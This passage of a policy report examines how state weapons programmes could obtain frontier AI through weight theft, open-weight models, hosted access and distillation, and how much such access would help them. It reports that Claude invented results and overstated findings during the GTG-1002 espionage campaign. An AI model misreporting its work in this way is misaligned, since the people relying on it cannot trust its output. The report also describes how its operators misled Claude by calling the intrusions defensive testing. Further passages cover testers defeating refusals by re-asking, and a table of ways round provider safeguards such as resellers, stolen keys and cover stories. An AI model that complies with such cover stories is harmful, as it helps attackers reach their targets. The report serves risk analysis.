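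These ratings apply to foreign thieves. A company is less able to protect its weights from its own government. RAND notes that security is significantly harder in countries where intelligence services conduct operations on their own soil. A weapons institute in such a country may find that the easiest closed weights to get are those of a domestic company.

### Whether the top level is feasible soon

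Experts disagree about how much protection is possible. Some told RAND that SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. RAND took a position between these, expecting SL5 to need new hardware and probably help from national security agencies.

The optimistic case has become more concrete since then. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, who also led the 2024 report, proposes a national effort to reach SL5. Thiergart and colleagues belong to a task force that wants frontier developers to have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to be able to activate it within six months of deciding to. OpenAI's security chief and Anthropic's deputy security chief contributed to the draft but do not necessarily endorse all of it.

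According to the draft, existing AI chips lack some of the security features it requires, new chips take years to develop, and detecting malicious material hidden in training data remains an unsolved research problem. Gekker and colleagues argue that no single company can handle threats from states. They disclose that some of them would profit from more security spending, but RAND had reached much the same view about SL5 two years earlier.

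Much of the burden would fall on research. The draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues would keep the weights in enclaves, each within a single building and on a network with no outside connection. Staff would have to test and sign all code before it ran there. Transfers between enclaves above a strict limit would travel on encrypted physical media, which might make it infeasible to train one model across several sites. One speculative workaround is to carry updates between sites once a day.

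The experts RAND interviewed also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some insisted that weights can't be secure unless developers cut the number to the "low tens", while others considered such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. They were just as divided over limiting how fast data can leave the system. Supporters thought limits would barely affect legitimate work, while critics expected them to severely disrupt it and provide little protection.

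Nobody can determine how much these measures would slow research without trying them at a working developer. A company that adopts them alone risks falling behind its competitors, so it has a reason to wait. But if it waits until a theft, it can't then build SL5 in six months, because the buildings and chips have to be ready first. Even if the task force meets its target, the most capable states will have at least two more years to steal weights from developers without SL5.

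## Open weights, paid access and distillation as routes

Stealing a model's weights makes sense only if the stolen model is much better than anything a weapons institute can get more easily. The institute could download an open-weight model, use a hosted model through an account, or rely on a domestic developer that has improved its own model by distilling a foreign one. These routes need no break-in, and parts of them are legal.

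### Control after an open release

Downloading an open-weight model is generally lawful unless sanctions, an export rule or the licence forbids it. Some licences forbid military use, but developers have trouble enforcing this restriction. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) gives the example of Meta, whose open-weight models were allegedly used for Chinese military purposes despite an explicit ban in the licence.

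Access to open-weight models also lasts, since the developer can't recall the copies. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests advanced models, calls the resulting risk of misuse persistent and irreversible. The provider of a hosted model can change or withdraw it at any time, so a weapons institute planning a five-year project might prefer an older open-weight model that it can keep using.

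The developer can't monitor those copies either, and users can often train away a model's refusals, just as a thief could with stolen weights. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, puts the cost of doing this at a few thousand dollars of computing for the newest open-weight model from the Chinese developer Zhipu (Z.ai). Sometimes users don't need to retrain the model at all. When the Chinese model DeepSeek V4-Pro refused a few of AISI's hacking tasks, the testers got past the refusals by asking again.

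Open-weight models are equally easy to get whether they were released in 2023 or last week, so the vulnerability rating has to depend on how capable the best one is. A convenient measure is how far open models lag behind closed ones. If the lag is four months, keeping a programme away from closed models denies it a new ability for about four months, until an open model catches up. The same controls would achieve much more if the lag were two years.

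### How far open models trail closed ones

In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. It used its Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many standard tests into one score. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, it took the best open model then available and found the latest date on which the leading model was not significantly better. The lag is the time since that date.

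To judge whether a gap was significant, Epoch AI recalculated the index many times on resampled test results. It counted an open model as having caught up if it beat the older closed model in at least 5% of the samples, which is a lenient standard for open models. If Epoch AI had required a strictly higher score, the lag would have been six months.

Kimi K2.6, for example, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI released with open weights in April 2026, scores 151.6 on the index. OpenAI's GPT-5 from August 2025 scores 150.0, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro from November 2025 scores 153.5. On the strict comparison, Kimi K2.6 was at least five months behind when it was released.

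Epoch AI also found an average gap of 8 points, about the same as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. OpenAI released those two models more than eight months apart, which is another reason to treat four months as a low estimate.

The true lag could be longer still. Epoch AI notes that open models tend to do worse on private tests, plausibly because their developers tune them harder for public ones, and that leading companies don't always release their best models. *How far behind are open models*, an article on the forum LessWrong, compares the two kinds of test and suggests that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. That comparison could overstate the gap on private tests if outside hosting companies run open models badly.

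Estimates for hacking skills are similar. AISI compared GLM-5.2, Zhipu's June 2026 model, with earlier closed models. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a newer figure for GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3.

| Estimate | Ability measured | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | 4 months, or 6 on the strict test |
| AISI, 2025 models | Hacking | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI, mid-2026 | Hacking | 4 months on short tasks, almost 7 on simulated networks |
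| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

Four to eight months seems a reasonable range for general ability. None of these studies measured weapons science, and AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities from its hacking tests.

### The British and American tests of Kimi K3

An average lag can hide large differences between tasks, as Moonshot's next major model, Kimi K3, shows. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested the model's hacking skills shortly before the planned release of its weights. They published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July and updated it in August. Moonshot later released the weights under a custom licence, according to TechInformed.

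The institutes used two tests. ExploitBench gives a model 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine and measures how far it gets towards a working attack. The highest level is running any code the attacker likes on the victim's machine. The Last Ones is a simulated company network of about 20 machines, with a 32-step attack path that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Each model had ten attempts at the network, of up to 100 million tokens each.

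| Result | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Leading closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaws exploited to the highest step, out of 41 | 0 | 0 | 20 on average |
| Average step reached on the network, out of 32 | 17 | 11 | 28.5 |
| Complete attacks in ten attempts | 1 | Not stated | 6 and 7 for the two best |

Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench overall, against 24% for GLM-5.2. The zero for GLM-5.2 in the table comes from The Decoder. So an open model can make steady progress on the easier parts of a job and still fail completely at the hardest part. If weapons work is similar, saying that open models are generally a few months behind the frontier would overstate what a programme gains by downloading one.

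UK AISI and CAISI attach several caveats. They could run only a selection of tests because of how Moonshot hosted Kimi K3, and their overall hacking score for the model is less certain than the scores for other models because it rests on ExploitBench alone. The simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and its designers had built in a route through it. One complete attack in ten attempts is also weak evidence of how often the model would succeed, since it is statistically consistent with a true success rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%.

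The institutes also switched off the closed models' outer safeguards to measure their full ability. An ordinary customer can't do that. Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks, so a user whom the closed models would refuse might get more help from Kimi K3 than the scores suggest.

Running Kimi K3 privately takes a lot of hardware. The model has 2.8 trillion weights, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026). At one byte per weight, that is 2.8 terabytes, which would fill the memory of at least 35 H100 chips. A well-funded state institute could probably get that many, but a small group might have to use a weaker model.

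### Chinese military use of open-weight models

The public evidence that the Chinese military uses open-weight models is stronger than the evidence about what it uses them for. With Meta's models, Özcan and colleagues name neither the system nor its task. The military reportedly used DeepSeek's models for non-combat duties in early 2025. The House Homeland Security Committee's report has an annex on Zhipu and the Chinese military's Cyberspace Force, which suggests an interest in hacking or network defence. None of this is documented work on nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.

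The Meta case also involves a different route from the two Chinese ones. The Chinese military could get Meta's weights without Meta's consent because they were public. A Chinese developer can supply the Chinese military directly, so China's weapons institutes could still ask for weights even if every Chinese company stopped releasing them publicly.

### What the provider of a hosted model can detect

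Providers of hosted models use four main controls, and each has a known weakness.

| Control | What it can detect | How users get round it |
|---|---|---|
| Identity checks | False details, or one payment method behind many accounts | Resellers, or access keys stolen from real customers |
| Location limits | Connections from a barred country, or a barred owner | Proxy services and other companies' cloud platforms |
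| Refusals | Requests that look harmful | A harmless explanation for the work |
| Account monitoring | Unusual volume, repetition or timing | Mixing the activity with ordinary customers' requests |

Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) explains how Chinese developers bought access from commercial resellers that ran large networks of fraudulent accounts. When Anthropic banned one account, another replaced it, and one network managed more than 20,000 accounts at once. The resellers often gained access through programmes for students, security researchers and start-ups, and Anthropic has since tightened its checks on these.

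Someone else can also gain access to an honest customer's account. In a criminal case that Anthropic described in September 2026, an attacker used a stolen access key for about three weeks. An identity check on that account would have found a genuine company. Even separating foreign from domestic users is hard at short notice. When the US government restricted foreign access to two Anthropic models in June 2026, the company had to disable them for everyone.

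State-linked groups have used such access. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a campaign by a group it calls GTG-1002, which it attributed in November with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored actor. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the operators built a framework around Claude's coding agent and told the model that it was doing defensive security testing. Claude then did an estimated 80% to 90% of the tactical work, including finding weaknesses, stealing passwords and sorting the stolen data. The campaign had about 30 targets in technology, finance, chemicals and government, and a few intrusions succeeded. Claude's output also overstated findings and included some invented results, so the operators had to check it.

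The GTG-1002 case was espionage, not weapons development. Chemical companies were among the targets, but spies have many commercial reasons to be interested in them. The case does show that a state-linked group could get access to a hosted American model and mislead it about the purpose of the work. It also shows that the provider could notice, at least when the activity involved attacks on 30 organisations.

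A later Russian case comes closer to weapons. Anthropic reports that a group it calls GTG-20006, whose methods and targets fit Russian state espionage, used AI throughout a campaign against more than 20 organisations. The group copied the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone parts. It also stole the complete software development kit for a drone's vision system and spent several days taking it apart to learn the design, parts list and suppliers. The AI helped to steal conventional military technology, not to design it. But the same report lists conventional weapons development as one of seven kinds of misuse that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, so some users have tried to get that kind of help from Claude too.

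A weapons institute would probably be harder to spot than these hackers. If ten engineers each asked 20 questions on 250 working days, they would produce 50,000 exchanges a year, a small number for a large provider. The questions would be varied, and many would be about faulty code or heat transfer. Filters for dangerous content could catch a question about a weapon, but not an ordinary engineering question from a weapons engineer. Vulnerability on this route is therefore high for routine help and lower for openly weapons-related help.

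### How distillation works

In distillation, developers train one model, the *student*, on the answers of a stronger model, the *teacher*. At each point in an answer, the student assigns a probability to every possible next token, and training adjusts the student's weights to make the teacher's choice more likely. After enough examples, the student tends to handle new questions in a similar way to the teacher.

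The teacher model can also grade the student model's attempts at a task, and training then reinforces whatever earned a good grade. Answers that spell out the reasoning step by step are particularly valuable because the student can learn the method as well as the result.

Most distillation is legitimate. Toner (2026) told a Senate committee that researchers favour methods, such as distillation, that automatically produce large volumes of good training data. Companies use it to make smaller versions of their own models, and the Allen Institute for AI used it for its open model Olmo 3. CNAS (2026) reserves the term *adversarial distillation* for large-scale extraction through unauthorised access to American systems on behalf of a foreign adversary. Legitimate and adversarial distillation use the same training method but differ in whether access is authorised and who receives the results.

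### The 2026 disclosures and the replies

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

| Developer | Alleged exchanges | Abilities sought | Evidence that Anthropic cites |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading, avoiding censored topics | Account data that led to specific researchers |
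| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Coding, tool use, data analysis, vision | Account data that matched senior staff's public profiles |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding, tool use | Account data, and timing that matched its product plans |

DeepSeek is the best known of the three, but it accounts for less than 1% of the exchanges.

Anthropic later reported larger figures. It told two senators that Alibaba had used about 25,000 fake accounts for 28.8 million exchanges between April and June 2026, Tom's Hardware reports. In September it linked nearly 200 million exchanges to suspected campaigns and named Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai among those responsible, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. The totals may overlap, so adding them could double-count some exchanges.

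Other American developers have made similar complaints. OpenAI says it disrupted an effort to extract its models' hidden reasoning and links part of it to people associated with Moonshot (VOA, *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models*, 2026). Google reported one campaign of more than 100,000 prompts against its Gemini model (Computer Weekly). It blamed "commercially motivated" actors without naming any (The Deep View, *OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning*). The accusations go back to at least 2024, when Microsoft researchers allegedly saw people connected with DeepSeek take large amounts of data through OpenAI's service (Just Security).

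In July, Moonshot denied to a Chinese newspaper that distillation explains Kimi K3's performance and credited changes to the model's architecture. The denial concerns only that model, so it doesn't answer the February accusation about earlier activity. Neither Moonshot nor Z.ai immediately replied to Reuters in November. In a dispute separate from the one over distillation, Alibaba is challenging a US decision to label it a "Chinese military company", which it says has "no basis in fact or law", according to eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*.

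The accusers hold the account records, and outsiders can't inspect them. The accusers also compete with the companies they accuse, and Anthropic supports the export controls that its findings help to justify. The records are still the right kind of evidence for who sent the questions, but they are much weaker evidence of what the senders gained.

### How much ability distillation transfers

To measure properly how much distillation helps, researchers would train the same student model with and without the teacher's answers and compare the results. No independent group appears to have published such a test for any of these campaigns. Anthropic claims that Chinese developers' progress depends "in significant part" on what they extracted from American models, but the number of exchanges can't establish that.

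The best outside evidence that Chinese developers gain substantially from distillation is that two of them were reportedly delayed after American companies made it harder. Z.ai planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November 2026 but missed the date. A person familiar with the matter told Reuters that better safeguards against distillation were part of the reason, and The Business Times reports that the safeguards also slowed Moonshot.

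This evidence is anonymous, though, and other factors may have contributed. GLM-5.5 has about 3 trillion weights, four times as many as the model behind Z.ai's previous release, so it would have been a difficult project anyway. New American limits on renting computing power abroad also took effect that month.

Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, told VOA that distillation mainly helps with *post-training*, which refines how a finished base model handles particular tasks. Chip limits have more effect on building the base model, which takes a great deal of computing power. If Chan is right, distillation can speed up releases between flagship models, but it can't replace the chips needed to train a new generation.

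A weapons programme would benefit only indirectly from distillation. A student model is trained on the teacher's answers, so it gains little weapons knowledge from a teacher that refuses questions about weapons. The February campaigns mostly sought general abilities such as coding and reasoning. The programme would also have to obtain the student model, either by arrangement with the developer or through an open release. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai all release weights, so the main effect of distillation is probably to shorten the lag of open models. An assessor who included that effect in the lag and also treated distillation as a separate route would count the same gain twice.

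Anthropic considers distilled models unlikely to keep the safeguards of the models they learned from. In CAISI's tests, one DeepSeek model complied with every request for help with hacking and scams, while comparable American models refused nearly all of them, according to an article in Just Security that argues for restrictions on Chinese models. That fits Anthropic's view, but a model built without distillation could behave the same way if its developer put little effort into safeguards.

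### The dispute over restricting open weights

Supporters of restrictions point out that a company can't undo the release of a dangerous model, but can later release a safe one it held back. Restrictions would also lengthen the lag between closed and open models. AISI describes this lag as preparation time, in which defenders can use the best closed models before similar abilities become available to everyone without the same safeguards.

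They can also point to actual misuse. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that, in October 2026, researchers at the security company CrowdStrike said hackers had used a DeepSeek model against organisations in 14 countries. The House Homeland Security Committee cites an American developer's finding that Zhipu's newest open model builds complete attacks about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had judged too dangerous for general release five months earlier. If anyone can download an equally capable model within five months, keeping the original private achieves little.

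Özcan and colleagues favour a middle course, in which developers would release a model more openly only after showing that they had dealt with its risks. Most small models would be unaffected. The approach depends on tests that can reveal a dangerous ability before release, and on developers in several countries agreeing to use them.

Opponents argue that restrictions mostly change where people get their models. The House committee's own findings partly support this. American companies adopt Chinese open-weight models because they are cheap and adaptable, and because no American open model competes at the same price and performance. If American developers released even fewer weights, more of these customers would presumably turn to Chinese suppliers. The committee adds that a downloaded model's origin is hard to trace once users adapt and rename it. A ban could push more users towards private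 copies like these, or to account resellers like those the distillers used.

The evidence for this shift concerns ordinary businesses, which had a good legal alternative. A weapons institute under a broad ban might not have one, though it would also be more willing than a delivery company to break the law.

Openness also helps defenders. Hugging Face, which hosts open models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's models broke into its systems in July 2026. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, says systems that stop one attack can help to stop millions more, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the article, calls this overstated because attackers adapt much faster than an organisation such as a hospital. Openness does help defend against hacking, but it is hard to see an equivalent benefit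 for weapons design, where an open model does little to protect anyone from the weapon.

China may soon provide a test of these arguments. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains that on 16 October 2026 the country's commerce ministry proposed adding 40 technologies, many of them in AI, to its export control list. In the meantime, companies must register exports of these technologies. The draft would ban the export of AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure, and it could limit the overseas use of "world-leading" language models. Ding and Anderson report that Alibaba has already withheld the weights of its latest flagship model, and that Tencent and Moonshot have reduced the hacking abilities of recent models.

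However, Beijing has not decided to close China's models. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, notes that Xi Jinping called in July for both open-source development and "security and controllability", and argues that the government has not yet decided how to balance them.

The effect of any restriction depends on who is trying to get the model. Suppose Chinese and American rules together lengthened the lag of open models behind the frontier from four months to twelve. A North Korean institute with no other source would wait eight months longer for each new ability. If it could buy access to a hosted model through a reseller, it might lose almost nothing, although it would have to show its questions to a foreign company. The rules would not affect a Chinese institute that gets models directly from Chinese developers.

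## What AI would add to a weapons programme

Assessing consequence by uplift means comparing a weapons programme that uses diverted AI with the same programme without it. The two may differ in time, cost, quality, concealment or the number of specialists needed.

Many risk analysts use "consequence" more broadly. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) counts casualties, escalation between states and loss of trust as consequences. Those harms depend partly on whether a government decides to use its weapons, and that decision belongs under threat. Measuring consequence only by the programme's gain avoids counting the decision twice. But a six-month gain looks the same for a nuclear programme as for a drone programme, so an assessor always has to state which weapon the gain concerns.

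### Measuring the gain

Time is usually the most useful measure, but saving time on one task does not always finish the weapon sooner. Suppose a programme needs two years to design a weapon and five years to produce the material for it, and does both at once. If AI halves the design time, the weapon arrives no sooner. It would arrive a year earlier if the design work could start only once the material was ready.

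If tasks follow one another and AI makes a share *f* of the work *s* times faster, the programme takes (1 − *f*) + *f*/*s* of its original time. Making a fifth of the work ten times faster gives 0.8 + 0.02 = 0.82, a saving of 18%. Even if AI did that fifth instantly, the saving would be only 20%. The programme's bottlenecks therefore matter at least as much as the model's capability.

Bajema and Zarka (2025) collected expert views on those limits in *Revolution or Evolution?*, a study for the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation (VCDNP), a research organisation. Over a year, with funding from a Pentagon agency, they interviewed specialists, held a workshop and ran a survey of about 150 questions on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Most core questions received between 17 and 53 answers. Most respondents came from the United States and allied countries, and they gave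 opinions rather than test results.

A cost saving matters little to a government that would pay almost anything for the weapon, but more to one that has to choose between projects. Needing fewer specialists helps a small country most, and also means fewer people know the secret. Quality, which includes accuracy and reliability, can improve without the programme finishing any earlier.

AI can make a weapons programme easier to hide if it lets the programme use smaller buildings, make fewer foreign purchases or run fewer visible tests. Bajema and Zarka list a smaller production footprint among the possible effects of combining AI with 3D printing and robotics. AI can also make a programme harder to hide, for instance if staff send revealing questions to a model hosted by a foreign company.

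Any of these changes can be negative, because general models sometimes give plausible but wrong answers, and a team could lose three months following one. An assessor should therefore estimate the net gain after staff have checked the answers, which is smaller than the gain from the good answers alone.

### Why novices and state laboratories gain differently

Most of the knowledge a novice lacks is in textbooks and papers, and a general model can easily supply much of it. A state laboratory already has this literature, staff who know it and perhaps decades of its own records, so the same answers add little. Bajema and Zarka point out that scientists solved many problems of weapons development long ago by traditional methods, so AI can make only marginal improvements.

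However, a state laboratory can use AI answers that would be worthless to a novice, because it has specialists who can spot mistakes and equipment to test ideas. The summary of Bajema and Zarka's expert survey describes AI as "an accelerator, not an equaliser". Many of the experts they interviewed thought that anyone who needs AI to answer basic technical questions probably can't put the answers into practice.

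The study gives no single ranking of which states would gain most from AI. Its main text suggests that states with strong expertise and resources would. Its appendix says AI would probably matter more to countries newly seeking nuclear weapons than to established nuclear powers, which have already refined their designs. For biological and chemical weapons, the appendix says the largest advantage would probably go to mid-level actors, such as scientists who know their field but not how to make a weapon. These findings are compatible if AI helps most when a team has the skill to use an answer but doesn't yet have it.

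The benefit also depends on the kind of AI. *Predictive* models learn one narrow task from carefully selected data. *Generative* models, which include today's frontier models, produce text, code or images on almost any subject. Most of the nuclear respondents thought predictive tools could aid weapons design if good data were available, but expected only modest help from generative ones. Much of what an established power could gain may therefore come from tools it builds itself, which controls on frontier models would not affect.

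A programme could still build such a tool from a frontier model, by training it further on classified data or connecting it to a private database to draw answers from. No weapons laboratory would want to upload that data to a foreign provider, so the programme would need the model's weights. For an established nuclear power, downloaded or stolen weights are therefore probably much more useful than an account with a hosted model.

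Even a capable state may be slow to benefit from AI. Bajema and Zarka note that AI specialists and weapons scientists rarely work in the same teams and that bureaucracy can delay or derail joint projects. This is a reason to discount estimates that equate access to a model with skilled use of it, although the discount should shrink as staff gain experience.

### What limits each type of weapon

The table separates the main limit on each kind of programme from the limits AI could ease. The first three rows follow Bajema and Zarka. The missile row is inferred from their remarks on delivery systems and from known procurement cases.

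| Weapon | Main limits | What AI could ease | What would remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | Materials and the facilities to make them | Some knowledge gaps, some production problems | Obtaining enough material |
| Chemical | Materials, safe handling, large-scale production | Early research, process efficiency | Supplies and skilled chemists |
| Biological | Hands-on knowledge, testing | Early research, routine laboratory work | Making an agent work reliably outside the laboratory |
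| Missiles | Testing, specialised parts | Simulation, guidance software | Flight tests and parts |
| Conventional targeting | Time and staff to analyse information | Much of the analysis | Sensors, accurate data, weapons to use |

**Nuclear weapons.** The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security* (2026), an update from an industry body of AI developers, calls access to nuclear material the main bottleneck, ahead of hazardous knowledge. Bajema and Zarka reach the same conclusion, writing that the basic science is in the open literature and that AI cannot produce the material or replace experience of working with it. Their agreement is weaker evidence than two independent findings would be, because the Frontier Model Forum developed its findings in 2025 workshops with the VCDNP.

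The forum's update also concerns a different problem, malicious actors who might steal material from civilian sites or sabotage the sites. It leaves out weapons development, partly because the relevant information is classified. It identifies three ways AI might help such people: drawing together scattered public information, planning an attack and deceiving staff. A state that produces its own material has no need to break into a civilian plant, and its difficulty is instead building and running the facilities.

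AI may be able to ease that difficulty somewhat. Respondents to the VCDNP survey thought it could help to improve production and find faults, though scarce data and the complexity of the process would limit the benefit. Even small improvements can be valuable. If production takes five years and is the main bottleneck, making it 10% shorter saves six months, as much as halving a year of design work that holds up everything else. The material bottleneck is therefore a good reason to doubt large claims about what AI would add, but not to assume it would add nothing.

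An established nuclear power already has its nuclear material. Bajema and Zarka think AI could help it keep old weapons reliable, which would improve quality or reduce cost.

Bajema and Zarka expect AI to bring incremental gains to chemical weapons programmes. Traditional agents already work, so a programme has little reason to innovate. It also still needs large supplies, suitable equipment and people who can handle dangerous substances safely. Respondents strongly agreed that predictive tools can help with early research, but they thought it an overstatement to say that AI and robotics could automate most stages of production.

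Many of these limits are already weak for a state with a large chemical industry. AI might help such a state most with quality or concealment, for instance if research led to an agent that existing controls did not cover. The study's experts expected AI to improve known kinds of agent and did not foresee fundamentally new ones, which makes a large gain of this sort less likely.

**Biological weapons.** AI could help most at the start of a biological programme, when scientists search the literature and compare ideas. The later stages depend on hands-on skill, and living organisms behave unpredictably, so a promising design may fail in the laboratory or outside it. Medicine and agriculture generate plenty of data for the early work. Weaponisation has few civilian uses, so there is little data to train a model on. A state with records of an earlier programme could partly fill that gap.

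The size of the gain also depends on the state's aim. According to Bajema and Zarka, interest has moved from large battlefield attacks towards covert and targeted ones. A programme with a smaller aim needs less production capacity, so research would make up more of its work and AI could speed up a larger share of the programme.

**Missiles.** According to the study, AI could improve the navigation, targeting and survivability of delivery systems. But missile programmes need specialised parts, which is why so many of the US Treasury's cases involve electronics and machinery. They also need flight tests to find faults that simulations miss. North Korea's repeated launches of intercontinental missiles suggest that a determined state still does a lot of testing.

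Better simulation could let a state skip a few missile tests, which would save money and time. The greater benefit might be concealment, since other governments watch these tests closely and would have fewer to observe. Experienced programmes may well gain more than new ones, because they can check their simulations against years of flight data that a newcomer lacks.

AI can directly ease the main limit on conventional targeting, which is the time people need to go through images, intercepted messages and other data. *Artificial Intelligence, Non-Proliferation and Disarmament* (Reinhold, Hoffberger-Pippan and colleagues, 2025) describes an American project that aims to cut the time between detecting a target and firing at it from 20 minutes to 20 seconds. It also reports that Russia's war in Ukraine has become a testing ground for AI that monitors troop movements and translates intercepted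 communications.

Much of this work does not need a frontier model, since small systems can recognise ships or vehicles on modest hardware. A general model adds most where the information is mixed, such as reports in several languages. The gain depends on accuracy as well as speed, because a fast system that selects the wrong targets may be worth less to an army than a slower, more accurate one.

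The VCDNP respondents expected AI's greatest near-term effects to be in planning, operational support and disinformation rather than in making weapons. A government could use AI to spread false reports of a chemical attack without possessing any chemical weapon. That would not count as a gain for the weapons programme under any of the five measures, so an assessor who wants to cover such disinformation needs a separate heading for it.

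These judgments were made in September 2025 and could soon be out of date. Bajema and Zarka expect that robots and more capable models could eventually reduce the need for hands-on knowledge. That would weaken their main reason for caution about how much AI would add to a biological weapons programme sooner than it would weaken the main obstacle to a nuclear programme, which also needs large industrial plants.

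### What a trial with novices can measure

Experiments on AI and weapons-related skills are scarce. In a randomised trial by Hong and colleagues, 153 novices attempted biological laboratory work. On the main outcome, 5.2% of those with access to AI models from mid-2025 succeeded, compared with 6.6% of those without.

If the two groups were about the same size, four people succeeded in one and five in the other. By a rough calculation, the effect of AI on the success rate could be anywhere from a fall of nine percentage points to a rise of six. The trial is therefore decent evidence against a huge effect on novices, but it is consistent with AI nearly doubling their success rate. Newer models could also perform differently.

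The trial can't measure uplift to states, and enlarging it wouldn't help, because its participants lacked basic experience and a state can hire people who have it. If 95% of an experienced team would complete the same work with or without AI, the success rate would show no benefit even if AI halved the time they needed. Another tool might help novices a great deal by explaining routine techniques but do nothing for professionals who already know them.

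A more relevant trial would give experienced teams their usual equipment and several months, then compare how fast and how well they solved problems resembling a real bottleneck with and without AI. The teams would still lack a state's classified data. Developers would also struggle to choose realistic nuclear problems because, as the Frontier Model Forum explains, they lack access to the sensitive information needed to design good tests.

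### Developers' thresholds for state-level help

AI developers have to decide what to do before such evidence exists. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* describes the policy's *if-then* principle, under which the company introduces stricter safeguards if a model reaches a certain level of ability. The wording of that level determines which kinds of help count towards it.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) has two levels for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. CBRN-3 concerns help to people with basic technical training. A model reaches CBRN-4, which Anthropic added in March 2025, if it could greatly improve the weapons development of a state programme that has moderate resources and its own experts in the field. The policy's three examples are designing novel weapons, substantially accelerating existing processes and dramatically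 reducing technical barriers. These correspond roughly to improving quality, saving time and reducing the number of specialists needed.

The working definition of CBRN-4 is much narrower. An AI system meets it by enabling a team with the skills of entry-level PhD biologists to approximate a world-class, state-backed bioweapons team. This test covers only biological weapons, although the level also includes chemical, radiological and nuclear ones. It also measures how far a weaker team catches up, so AI could greatly help a state that already has a world-class team without meeting the definition.

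Anthropic (2026) replaced the whole policy in February 2026. Its later levels, CB-1 and CB-2, cover only chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 concerns help to non-experts in making known weapons. CB-2 concerns novel weapons and originally meant significant help to threat actors such as moderately resourced teams with expert support, according to *CB Threat Models*, a set of notes on one of the company's system cards. (A system card is a developer's report on a model's abilities and safeguards.)

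In May 2026 Anthropic revised its CB-2 threshold. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* records that a model must now be able to substitute for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon. Anthropic describes the change as a clarification, but the old and new wordings set different tests. A model that made an expert team twice as fast would arguably have met the old wording, but it would not meet the new one if the team still needed its leading specialists.

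OpenAI and Google DeepMind define their thresholds differently. OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework distinguishes between helping novices create known threats and helping experts create new ones. Zhang's survey of developers' policies found that Google DeepMind's threshold for these weapons refers to "low to medium resourced actors".

| Developer and level | Who would get the help | What the help would achieve |
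|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, CBRN-3 (2025) | People with basic technical training | Obtaining, producing or deploying a weapon |
| Anthropic, CBRN-4 (2025) | Moderately resourced state programmes | A substantial improvement in weapons development |
| Anthropic, CB-1 (2026) | Non-experts | Making known chemical or biological weapons |
| Anthropic, CB-2 (since May 2026) | Anyone who lacks world-leading specialists | Replacing those specialists in making a novel weapon |
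| OpenAI, "high" (April 2025) | Novices | Creating known biological or chemical threats |
| OpenAI, "critical" (April 2025) | Experts | Developing a highly dangerous new threat |
| Google DeepMind | Low to medium resourced actors | Severe harm |

Only CBRN-4 mentions state programmes. OpenAI's "critical" level could include a state's experts, but it would not cover faster production of a known weapon. That may be the most likely benefit for a state that wants a dependable arsenal.

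Anthropic judged that Mythos Preview had probably crossed CB-1, partly because the model could save "even experts substantial time", in the words of *CB Threat Models*. It still considered the catastrophic risk in this category "very low but not negligible" after mitigations such as filters and access controls. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that the model had not crossed CB-2.

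Both June statements can be true under the revised definition, since a model can greatly help a well-resourced team without replacing its best people. Under the original wording, the same finding would have come much closer to the threshold, at least if the help extended to novel weapons. An assessor therefore should not take "below CB-2" to mean that the consequences of state use would be low. The phrase "without safeguards" describes what someone who stole the weights might get, while an ordinary user of the hosted model would face the company's filters.

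These findings are a developer's judgments about its own products, and developers use a different baseline from the one a route assessment needs. For CBRN-3, Anthropic compares what an attacker could do with full access to the model against what the same attacker could do with the online resources of 2023. It admits that this comparison is hard to make in practice. The approach suits a company that wants to track the total risk from its models over time.

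A stolen model, like diverted chips, helps a weapons programme only to the extent that it improves on the programme's best alternative. That alternative may be an open-weight model released long after 2023, so estimating the value of a theft requires a more recent baseline.

### The dispute over which weapons to count

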